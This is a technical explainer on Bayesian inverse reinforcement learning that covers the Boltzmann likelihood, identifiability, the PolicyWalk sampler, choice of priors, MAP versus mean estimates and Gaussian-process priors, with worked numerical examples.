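# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a probability distribution over reward functions

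## What it means to infer a distribution over rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the behaviour of a person or artificial agent to infer the reward function they are pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer specifies a reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a probability distribution over candidate reward functions and updates it using observed behaviour. The result is another distribution, which represents the remaining uncertainty about the reward function.

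*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover the costs it minimises, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to infer utility functions from people's choices. Stuart Russell posed the problem for learning agents in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three algorithms for it, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) formulated it as Bayesian inference.

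*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes applications that include predicting taxi drivers' routes and flying a remote-controlled helicopter through difficult manoeuvres. The helicopter system first inferred how an expert pilot traded off 24 features of the flight. Google Maps has since used inverse reinforcement learning for navigation worldwide. Systems at that scale generally return a point estimate, which is a single reward function. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to worry about this. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, no matter how much behaviour is observed, and in practice only a limited amount is available.

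### The decision problem and its inverse

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. Arora and Doshi illustrate it with a driver on a congested motorway as another car tries to merge. A state records the positions and speeds of the cars, and the actions include braking and accelerating. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function gives the immediate worth of each step to the driver, perhaps with a bonus for a safe gap and a penalty for lost time. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards from following it.

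Immediate reward is a poor guide to a good choice, since a step that pays nothing may lead somewhere that pays well. The Q-value of an action corrects for this. It is the expected discounted return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

Suppose a corridor lies between a walker and a prize with a reward of 10. Stepping into the corridor gives no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Taking the prize from inside the corridor has a Q-value of 10, so stepping in has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

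In the inverse problem, the observer knows the whole MDP except the reward function and, sometimes, the transition probabilities. The observer also has a set of demonstrations, which record the action the demonstrator took in each state visited. Often the observer wants the reward mainly to derive an apprentice policy, which is the policy the observer adopts based on the inferred rewards. The apprentice policy's regret is the return it loses compared with the optimal policy under the true reward. Copying the demonstrator's actions directly would be simpler, but a copied policy can become useless after a small change in the environment, whereas a reward function can still be used to rank the new possibilities.

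### From choices to probabilities

To reason backwards from choices, the observer needs a model of how rewards produce them. If the model had the demonstrator always choose the best action, a single slip would rule out the true reward for good. The usual model therefore makes good actions likely without making them certain. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its Q-value:

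$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a')}}.$$

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. When β is zero, the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random, and as β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing an optimal action approaches one. The sum in the denominator is the normaliser, which makes the probabilities of the actions in state *s* add up to one. Each state has its own normaliser, which contains Q-values and therefore depends on the candidate reward, so an observer has to include it when comparing two rewards.

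Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with a prior *P(R)*, the observer's distribution over reward functions before seeing anything. For demonstrations *D*, the posterior is

$$P(R\mid D)=\frac{P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}P(a\mid s,R)}{\sum_{R'}P(R')\prod_{(s,a)\in D}P(a\mid s,R')},$$

with an integral in place of the sum when the candidates form a continuum.

The demonstrations also record where each action led, so their full probability should include the probability of those transitions. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out this extra factor and show that it cancels when the observer knows the dynamics. The reward affects which actions the demonstrator takes but not where a given action leads, so the factor is the same for every candidate reward and multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in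 Bayes' rule. An observer who must also learn the dynamics cannot drop the factor, because the transitions are then evidence about the Q-values too. Even when the dynamics are known, computing the Q-values still requires the transition probabilities. It means solving the planning problem for each candidate reward, which a simple sampler may have to do thousands of times.

### Three candidate rewards, worked by hand

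As a small example, take an MDP with one state and two actions that ends after one action, so the Q-values are the immediate rewards. β is 2, and three candidate reward functions have equal prior probability. Reward A gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, written (1, 0). Reward B is (0, 1), and reward C is (3, 2).

Under A, the demonstrator takes the first action with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.881. Under B, the probability is 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.119. Under C, it is e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), and dividing the numerator and denominator by e⁴ gives e²/(e² + 1), the same probability as under A.

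The demonstrator takes the first action three times in a row. The likelihood of these choices is 0.881³ = 0.683 under A and under C, and 0.119³ = 0.0017 under B. The priors are equal and cancel, so dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three, 1.368, gives the posterior in the last row.

| Choices of the first action | A = (1, 0) | B = (0, 1) | C = (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
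| 1 | 46.8% | 6.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 0.9% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 49.9% |

Each choice of the first action multiplies the odds of B against A by e⁻², about 0.135, and each choice of the second divides them by the same factor. Two choices of the first and one of the second therefore leave B with a probability of 6.3%, the same as after a single choice of the first. Choices by a less reliable demonstrator are weaker evidence. With β at 0.5, three choices of the first action would still leave B at 10%.

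The likelihood also solves an old problem. Arora and Doshi point out that a reward of zero everywhere could explain any demonstrations, since it makes every action optimal. Under the Boltzmann model, (0, 0) gives each action a probability of 0.5. Three choices of the first action then have a likelihood of 0.125, less than a fifth of their likelihood under A.

A and C, meanwhile, never separate. A million further choices would leave them level.

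### Too little data, and data of the wrong kind

The 0.1% remaining on B and the even split between A and C are different kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from limited data and shrinks with more demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a rate for a non-Bayesian estimator and a close relative of the Boltzmann model. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. This error measure ignores differences in reward that don't affect behaviour, such as the difference between A and C.

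That other uncertainty is a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of the given kind could not single out the reward. The simplest case is a constant shift, like the 2 that separates C from A. A larger family of changes is called potential shaping. It assigns each state a number Φ(s), with zero for terminal states, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from *s* to *s′*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this never changes which policy is optimal, because the additions telescope. Along any route, the Φ of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ(s) for the starting state. All Q-values in a state therefore move by the same amount, which the normaliser cancels. In the one-state example, setting Φ to −2 turns A into C.

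Shaping can produce a reward function that looks quite different from the original but leads to the same behavior. If Φ is 10 in the corridor and zero elsewhere, the reward becomes 9 for stepping in, 0 for taking the prize, and −10 for turning back. A walker with these rewards acts in every state exactly like the one who wants the prize.

Cao and colleagues count how many dimensions of the reward function a known policy leaves undetermined. They consider agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, which leads to a choice rule of the same exponential form. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* unknown rewards. The policy gives only *n*(*k* − 1) independent probabilities, because those in each state must add up to one. That leaves *n* free numbers, one per state. On an eight-by-eight grid with four moves, a perfectly known policy would leave 64 of 256 dimensions undetermined.

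*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how far a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's policy determines the reward. The policy determines it up to potential shaping and one further freedom, which arises when the reward depends on the state that an action leads to. Behaviour then reveals only the average reward over possible next states. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 are indistinguishable from rewards of 1 and 3, since both average 2. If the odds change to nine to one in favour of the first state, the averages become 3.6 and 1.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ between training and use, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly may have any expected value.

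More demonstrations can resolve some, but not all, of the uncertainty about rewards in states the demonstrator has not visited. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator gives every action some probability, so every reachable state will eventually appear in the data. Uncertainty about the rewards of transitions that cannot be reached from the starting states remains however many demonstrations are collected. When the data set is small, the posterior may depend heavily on the prior in both cases.

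These results assume that the observer knows β. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so an observer who has to infer both cannot determine the scale of the reward from choices alone. Demonstrations in other environments can resolve some of the ambiguity about the reward, as discussed later under active learning. A separate section covers demonstrators who are not Boltzmann-rational.

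### What a point estimate hides

In the example, A and C tie for the most probable reward, so an algorithm that returns only one would choose whichever its tie-breaking rule favoured. The posterior mean is very nearly (2, 1), which is not one of the candidates. Neither result does any harm as long as the task stays the same, because the first action is best under A, C and the mean. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that ambiguity matters only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different outcomes in the use at hand.

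If we add a third action worth 1.5 under all three candidates, it is the best action under A, and an apprentice that takes the first action instead has a regret of 0.5. Under C the first action is best, and taking the third has a regret of 1.5. A point estimate of A or C determines the choice but omits the fact that the evidence was evenly divided between them. The posterior retains this information: the first action is worth 1 or 3 with about equal probability (and 0 in the unlikely case of B), while the third is certain to be worth 1.5.

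Which action is better depends on the attitude to risk. Two measures of the bad end of a distribution are common in this field. Value at risk (VaR) is the outcome at a chosen bad quantile. At the 10% level, the first action's VaR is 1, since outcomes worse than 1 have a total probability of only 0.1%. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the outcomes at or beyond that quantile, so unlike VaR it reflects how bad those outcomes are. The first action's CVaR, averaged over the worst tenth of the posterior, is 0.99 because it includes the 0.1% probability of B. The first action has the higher average return, about 2 to 1.5, but the third is better on either risk measure.

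### Computing a posterior and checking it

Three candidate reward functions fit in a table, but a reward function with a separate value for each of 64 states is a point in 64 dimensions, and the sum or integral in Bayes' rule is usually too hard to compute for such problems. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, explains the two standard ways to deal with this using an example where the only unknown is the strength of gravity, which an observer estimates from how long a feather takes to fall from three heights.

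Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples by a random walk that visits points in proportion to their posterior probability. At each step, the algorithm proposes a move from the current point. If a move and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the walk always accepts a move to a point of higher posterior probability, and accepts any other move with a probability equal to the new point's posterior probability divided by the current point's. The intractable denominator cancels in this ratio. In the three-reward example, a walk at A would always accept a move to C, and would accept a move to B about once in 400 tries. For the feather, the samples fall roughly between 0.14 and 0.25. Sampling is slow because successive samples resemble each other and the early ones still reflect the starting point.

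Variational inference replaces the walk with optimisation. The user picks a simpler family of distributions, such as bell curves, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to find the member closest to the posterior. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) write in *Variational Inference* that this tends to be faster than MCMC and copes better with large data sets, but that it lacks MCMC's guarantee of exact samples in the long run and generally understates the posterior's variance. Understating the variance is a serious problem for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, because the method's purpose is to report uncertainty.

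Either method yields credible intervals, ranges that contain the unknown quantity with a stated posterior probability. Delaunoy's variational fit for the feather implies a 90% interval of about 0.16 to 0.21. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the usual check, which is to simulate many data sets with known answers, compute a 90% interval from each, and count how many intervals contain the true value. About nine in ten should. In the three-reward example, if rewards A, B and C were equally common among demonstrators, about one in 800 of those who chose the first action three times would have reward B.

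A well-calibrated posterior may still be uninformative, since an observer who ignored the data and always reported the prior would pass the calibration check. Good calibration also doesn't show that the model behind the simulations is correct. Delaunoy's deliberately simple model of a falling feather leaves out air resistance, so its estimate of gravity is about a fiftieth of the true value of roughly 9.8 metres per second squared. The method could still pass the check perfectly, because the check uses simulated feathers, which also fall without air resistance.

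## The first Bayesian method: PolicyWalk, 2007

Ramachandran and Amir combined the Boltzmann model of the demonstrator with a choice of priors and a sampler, PolicyWalk, that draws reward functions from the posterior. Their reward depends only on the state, because demonstrations usually carry little information about the worth of individual actions and a reward with more parameters might overfit. With *N* states, a reward function is then a list of *N* numbers, each between −Rmax and Rmax.

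They assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward rather than exploring, and that the demonstrator's policy does not change over time. Each choice is then independent of the others given the reward function, so the learner can use scattered state-action pairs from a fallible demonstrator. Ng and Russell's linear program of 2000, by contrast, needs the demonstrator's whole policy as input.

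### What each prior assumes

Most of the priors in the paper draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. The uniform prior makes all values between −Rmax and Rmax equally likely, which suits an observer who knows only the range. For an observer who prefers not to specify a range, Ramachandran and Amir suggest giving equal weight to every assignment of real-valued rewards to the states. This fails with the Boltzmann likelihood because adding a constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the posterior has infinite total mass and cannot be normalized.

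The Gaussian and Laplace priors are for tasks in which most states have negligible rewards. Both peak at zero, but the Gaussian log density falls with the square of the reward and the Laplace log density with its absolute value. For example, a reward function that puts 2 on one state and another that puts 1 on each of two states are equally likely under the Laplace prior, while a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 makes the second about 2.7 times as likely. The Laplace prior is therefore the better match for a task with a few large rewards among many zeros.

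For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, the paper offers a Beta prior with density proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\frac{r}{R_{max}}\left(1-\frac{r}{R_{max}}\right)}}.$$

This Beta prior has peaks at both ends of the range from 0 to Rmax. But it is symmetric, so high rewards are as likely as low ones, and on average about a fifth of all states have rewards in the top tenth of the range. A Beta prior that made high-reward states rare would need unequal parameters.

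The Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, drops the independence assumption. Ramachandran and Amir use it for adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. A state there is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact, and neighbours often have similar rewards, since a locked door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. The prior is

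$$P(R)\propto\exp\Big(-J\sum_{(s,s')}R(s)R(s')-H\sum_s R(s)\Big),$$

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours. *J* sets how strongly neighbours influence each other and *H* pushes all rewards up or down. With the signs as printed, *J* has to be negative if neighbours are to have similar rewards. Gaussian-process priors, covered in the next section, express such similarities more flexibly.

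### How the sampler moves

A plain MCMC sampler would have to solve a planning problem at every step. PolicyWalk avoids most of this work by carrying along the optimal policy for its current reward function. It moves on a grid with spacing δ:

1. Pick a random grid point *R* and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions until no switch helps.
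2. Pick a neighbouring grid point *R̃* at random, for instance *R* with one state's reward raised by δ.
3. Compute the Q-values of π under *R̃* for all states and actions.
4. If no action beats π's choice in any state, π is still optimal. Otherwise, run policy iteration under *R̃*, starting from π, to find the new optimal policy.
5. Move to *R̃*, with its optimal policy, if the move passes the usual MCMC test, which compares the posterior at *R̃* with the posterior at *R*. If the move fails, keep *R* and π. Go back to step 2.

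Step 3 is cheap because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards. If *T*<sup>π</sup> is the matrix of transition probabilities under π, then

$$V^\pi=(I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R.$$

The inverse matrix depends on the policy but not on the reward, so the sampler can reuse it until the policy changes. When the policy changes, the new one usually differs from the old in only a few states, and a few rounds of policy iteration will find it.

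Suppose the walker is outside the corridor, with a prize of 10 inside and γ at 0.9, and can instead take a consolation prize of 8 immediately. Stepping in has a Q-value of 9. If the sampler lowers the main prize in steps of 0.1, stepping in remains the best action down to a prize of 8.9, where its Q-value is 8.01, so the sampler's first eleven moves need no planning. At 8.8 the Q-value falls to 7.92, the consolation prize becomes the better choice, and the sampler has to update its policy.

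The name PolicyWalk is still used for samplers that don't use the original grid. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2025)* used PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for one of its test environments. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo follows the gradient of the posterior to propose distant moves that still have a good chance of acceptance. For an environment with a separate random reward in every state, the paper used ValueWalk, a faster sampler that works with Q-values instead of rewards.

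### Planning for the mean reward

The sampler produces many reward functions, but the apprentice can follow only one policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the apprentice should follow the policy that is optimal for the mean of the sampled reward functions.

For a fixed policy π, let *w*(*s*, π) be the row of the inverse matrix that belongs to state *s*. The value of the policy from that state is *w*(*s*, π) · *R*. Averaging over the posterior gives

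$$\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s,R)]=w(s,\pi)\cdot\mathbb{E}[R]=V^\pi(s,\mathbb{E}[R]).$$

A policy's expected return is thus its return under the mean reward, so the policy optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected return. An optimal policy for an MDP is optimal from every state, so this holds wherever the apprentice starts.

In their theorem, Ramachandran and Amir state the stronger result that the mean-reward policy minimises the expected *p*-norm of the list of regrets, one from each starting state, for every *p*. The *p*-norm raises each regret to the power *p*, adds the results and takes the *p*-th root. For *p* = 1 the result follows from the argument above, because the norm is the sum of the regrets, and its expectation is the sum of the expected regrets, each of which is as small as possible. For larger *p* the norm also depends on whether large regrets occur together, and the linear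 argument no longer applies.

A small counterexample shows that the claim itself is false. Two rooms each have a left and a right door, and every door leads to a terminal state. Two reward functions, X and Y, are equally probable. In room 1, the left door gives a reward of 0 under X and 4 under Y, and the right door gives 3 under X and 0 under Y. In room 2, the left door gives 0 under X and 3 under Y, and the right door gives 4 under X and 0 under Y. The left door has the higher mean reward in room 1 and the right door has the higher mean reward in room 2, by 2 to 1.5 in each case. Discounting would scale all the regrets equally, so the table omits it.

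| Policy | Regrets under X | Regrets under Y | Expected norm, *p* = 1 | Expected norm, *p* = 2 | Expected largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in room 1, right in room 2 (best for the mean) | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Left in both rooms | 3, 4 | 0, 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The mean-reward policy does better for *p* = 1 but worse for *p* = 2 and for the largest regret, which is the limit as *p* goes to infinity. Replacing the 4s with a number close enough to 3 gives the same reversal for any *p* above 1.

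The case that still holds is the one most applications need, because the expected return from a random starting state is a weighted average over states. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this case of the theorem to identify the policy with the lowest expected regret under the posterior. The theorem also helps explain why a method can do without a posterior. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network with squared error on behaviour paired with known rewards. The network's output tends towards the mean reward given the behaviour, which is all an apprentice needs to maximise expected return. Objectives that aren't linear in the reward, such as CVaR, require the rest of the distribution (see the later section on cautious planning).

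### The missing normaliser

The theorem holds for any distribution over rewards, but the distribution in the 2007 paper has a flaw. Ramachandran and Amir begin with a separate normaliser for each observed choice. They then merge these into one number, call it a constant and drop it, which leaves a posterior proportional to the prior times

$$\exp\Big(\beta\sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)\Big).$$

But the normalisers change with the reward. In the earlier three-reward example, β is 2 and the demonstrator chooses the first action three times. That action is worth 1 under reward A = (1, 0) and 3 under reward C = (3, 2). Without the normalisers, A's score is e⁶ and C's is e¹⁸, which is e¹², or about 160,000, times as large. The true likelihoods are equal, because the product of C's three normalisers is also e¹² times the product of A's.

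The problem is worse with a uniform prior. Raising the reward of any state never lowers a Q-value, so the formula as printed reaches its maximum when every state has a reward of Rmax. All actions are equally good under that reward function, so the most probable explanation of any behavior would be that the demonstrator had no preferences.

Correcting the formula takes little extra computation when there are finitely many actions, since PolicyWalk already calculates the Q-values of all actions in step 3. Later work generally includes the normaliser. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, called the unnormalised exponential an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach, and they normalised over the actions in each state. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement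 Learning*, did the same with a modified PolicyWalk. The ValueWalk paper and the 2026 variational method, both by Bajgar and colleagues, also include the normaliser.

Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, measured the effect of omitting the normaliser in a related model, where a person chooses a whole trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. They proved that a learner can ignore the normaliser if it is the same for every reward. When rewards are weighted sums of features and the weight vector has unit length, this requires the features of all possible trajectories to form a sphere around zero, which is hard to arrange in practice.

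In one of Hoegerman and Losey's examples, a robot must learn whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. If the person holds it horizontally and β is 1, the formulas give odds of about 19 to 1 that horizontal is right. Without the normaliser, they give odds of about 31 to 1 for vertical, because the reward function for horizontal cups happens to have lower values throughout. They also simulated three robot tasks, with 100 simulated people per task and three demonstrations from each person. Ignoring the normaliser gave the largest errors in every task, for both noisy and consistent demonstrators.

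### The mixing theorem and its limits

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior and Rmax of order 1/*N*, PolicyWalk gets within ε of the posterior in a number of steps of order *N*² log(1/ε). Proofs that a random walk stops depending on its starting point in a reasonable time are rare.

The proof uses a 1993 result by Applegate and Kannan for densities whose logarithm is nearly concave, roughly meaning that they have no deep valleys for the walk to get stuck behind. Their bound contains a factor of e²ᵇ, where *b* limits how far the logarithm falls short of concavity. No Q-value can be larger in size than Rmax/(1 − γ), and the proof allows for at most *N* observations. The log-likelihood, again without normalisers, therefore lies within βN·Rmax/(1 − γ) of zero, and *b* is at most twice that. Setting Rmax to *c*/*N* for some constant *c* gives

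$$b=\frac{2\beta c}{1-\gamma},$$

which does not grow with the number of states.

But the same bound limits how much the data can change the prior. The log-likelihoods of any two reward functions differ by at most *b*, so their likelihoods differ by at most a factor of eᵇ. The posterior density is the prior density times the likelihood, divided by the average likelihood under the prior, so it lies between e⁻ᵇ and eᵇ times the prior density everywhere, however many states there are. Restoring the likelihood's normaliser only widens these limits to e⁻²ᵇ and e²ᵇ.

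These limits can be wide if *b* is large, but a large *b* makes the guarantee on the running time useless. When β is 2, γ is 0.5 and *c* is 0.25, *b* is 2. The data can then change the density by a factor of at most 7.4, and the bound on the number of steps includes a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which is tolerable. When γ is 0.9 and *c* is 1, *b* is 40 and the bound includes a factor of e⁸⁰. Collecting many more than *N* observations has a similar effect, because *b* grows in proportion to the number of observations per state.

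Restricting the rewards to small values changes the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir argue that this is not a real restriction, since multiplying the mean reward by a constant afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy. That is true, but it doesn't restore the original posterior. Sampling rewards that are *N* times smaller at the same β is equivalent to sampling the original rewards with β divided by *N*, which treats the demonstrator as far less reliable. For example, if we divide the three candidate rewards A, B and C by 100, three choices of the first action leave reward B with a probability of 32% instead of 0.1%. Multiplying by 100 afterwards restores the reward values but leaves the probability at 32%. Raising β by the same factor would keep the original posterior, but *b* would then grow with *N* and the bound would become exponential.

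The theorem gives only an upper limit, so none of this shows that PolicyWalk is slow in practice. The practical evidence is mixed. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that a simpler sampler without the grid worked just as well, and that the starting point mattered most. They got the best results by starting from the output of Ng and Russell's linear program, which the sampler then improved only slightly. They also report checking that 10,000 samples were enough for convergence, which is hard to reconcile with the effect of the starting point, because a converged walk should not depend on where it began.

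When Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested PolicyWalk on random MDPs and mazes, it did no better on average than the demonstrator, while their own sampler clearly outperformed even nearly optimal demonstrators. Their sampler both normalised the choices and inferred β, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. They attributed PolicyWalk's weaker performance to its restrictive prior.

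### The experiments of 2007

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and rewards drawn from Gaussian distributions. They simulated two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, and they controlled its learning rate so that it came close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The other maximised reward over a fixed number of future steps, slightly fewer than the task called for. Neither demonstrator was exactly Boltzmann-rational, and the learner used a uniform prior although the true rewards were Gaussian, so the learner's model was somewhat misspecified.

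The Bayesian method did substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm, the only other method in the comparison. The result held for both demonstrators and on both measures, which were the distance between the inferred and true rewards and the return lost by the apprentice.

In a separate test, on an MDP with 16 states, the authors examined the posterior itself. They generated many reward functions, kept those that led the demonstrator to produce the same trajectory, and plotted the rewards of two arbitrary states next to samples from PolicyWalk. The two sets of points looked very similar. This tests a posterior more directly than the error of its mean does, though it covers only two of the 16 dimensions and relies on judgement by eye. The missing normaliser should have pushed the samples visibly towards high rewards unless β was small, and the paper does not give the value of β. The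 code may have handled the normaliser correctly even though the printed formula does not.

The last experiment used the adventure games, in dungeons that the authors filled with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. The Ising prior recovered the rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors did. The authors already knew how the games worked when they chose the Ising prior, so the result shows the value of a good prior but not how to find one for an unfamiliar task.

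### Posterior mean or most probable reward?

Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean to the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the reward function with the highest posterior density, because a single peak poorly represents a posterior that has several. The mean also minimises the expected squared error of the inferred rewards.

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim argue for the MAP reward over the mean, because the mean averages over all reward functions, including infinitely many that conflict with the demonstrations, and can therefore lead to a policy the demonstrator would reject. Their example is a chain of five states, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps to the left end. With γ at 0.9, the first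 action is optimal everywhere, and the demonstrations show it once in each state. The learner has to infer only the two end rewards, both between 0 and 1. Even with Gaussian priors centred on the true values, with a variance of 1, the mean reward makes jumping the better action at the left end, while the MAP reward gives the correct policy. With a uniform prior, the mean reward gives the wrong action in two states, and the MAP reward still gives the correct policy.

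The example is weaker evidence against using the mean than it appears. Cutting off the Gaussian priors at 0 and 1 moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54, far from the true rewards of 0.1 and 1. If a step off either end leaves the agent in place, the first action is best at the left end only when the left reward is below about 0.26 times the right one. The prior means are well above that ratio, so the learner starts with a mean that favours jumping, and five choices by a demonstrator modelled as fallible are not enough to change that.

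Whether the mean reward function can contradict the demonstrator depends on β. The reward functions that make a given policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so any average of them also makes that policy optimal. As β goes to infinity, demonstrations in every state rule out every reward function that doesn't make the demonstrated policy optimal, so the mean agrees with the demonstrator. The two can disagree only when β is finite, meaning the learner allows for mistakes, and then departing from the demonstrated action may be the right response to the evidence.

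Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates in gridworlds, using the same prior and likelihood for both and including the normaliser. Each learner saw ten trajectories of 50 steps. The table gives the distance between the inferred and true feature weights and the return lost by the apprentice, averaged over ten data sets. Choi and Kim drew the true weights from the Gaussian prior.

| Grid and number of weights | Prior | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Return lost, mean | Return lost, MAP |
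|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 | Uniform | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24 × 24, 144 | Uniform | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32 × 32, 64 | Uniform | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32 × 32, 256 | Uniform | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| 24 × 24, 36 | Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24, 144 | Gaussian | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32, 64 | Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
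| 32 × 32, 256 | Gaussian | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Choi and Kim conclude that MAP was consistently better than the posterior mean on both measures. Their figures support this for the Gaussian prior, but with the uniform prior, the posterior mean was closer to the true weights in all four cases and lost less return in one of them.

The Gaussian results are puzzling because the theorem implies that the policy for the mean reward should have the highest expected return when the posterior is correct. If the difference between losses of 2.21 and 0.16 isn't chance, something other than the choice of estimate must explain it. One possible cause is that the likelihood allowed for errors, while the demonstrator in these tests was optimal. Another is that the sampler had not converged. Choi and Kim find the MAP estimate by following the gradient of the posterior, which took far less time than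 sampling but may lead to a local peak. They report no results for the sampler with 576 or 1,024 weights.

In a simulated car race with 3,150 states, small differences in the reward weights had large effects on the learned policy. A demonstrator who liked speed gave a weight of 1 to the goal and 0.1 to driving fast. The mean estimate put these at 0.96 and 0.32, and the MAP estimate at 1.00 and 0.29. The demonstrator's policy reached the goal in about 20 steps. The policy learned from the MAP estimate took 25, and the one learned from the mean estimate took 33 because it spent longer driving fast around the track. For a second demonstrator, who preferred low speeds, both estimates led to the right policy.

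The other argument for MAP is that it unifies earlier methods. Many of them maximise the sum of two terms, one for how well a reward fits the demonstrations and one for how plausible the reward is on its own. If we treat the first term as a log-likelihood and the second as a log-prior, maximising the sum gives the MAP reward. Ramachandran and Amir had already stated that Ng and Russell's algorithm for a fully known optimal policy amounts to MAP estimation with a Laplace prior. Choi and Kim extend the idea to five more algorithms. Maximum margin planning, which seeks a reward that makes the demonstrator's policy beat all others by a clear margin, corresponds to a Gaussian prior once its extra loss term is removed. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which makes trajectories exponentially more likely the higher their return, and Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories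 both correspond to a uniform prior.

For some of these methods, the "likelihood" is only an exponentiated score of fit. Choi and Kim define it up to a constant of proportionality, but in a true likelihood that constant may depend on the reward, as it did in the 2007 method. Omitting it does not affect the equivalence, because the original algorithms maximised the same score. However, samples drawn from such a function may not represent the uncertainty about the reward, even when its peak is a useful estimate.

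## A Gaussian-process prior for nonlinear rewards: GPIRL, 2011

In Choi and Kim's tests, the reward was a weighted sum of features, so each feature's effect didn't depend on the others. Many preferences don't have this form. For example, a driver may like speed in general but dislike it near a police car. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, introduced GPIRL, which replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a prior over functions that does not fix their shape in advance.

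### A prior over functions

A Gaussian process gives the rewards of any finite set of states a joint Gaussian distribution, usually with mean zero. A function called the kernel sets the covariance between the rewards of each pair of states. The higher the covariance, the more similar the two rewards are likely to be. The Ising prior of 2007 linked only states that differed in a single fact, all with equal strength, whereas a kernel can vary the strength smoothly with the states' similarity. Because the kernel depends only on the states' features, it also extends to environments the learner has never seen.

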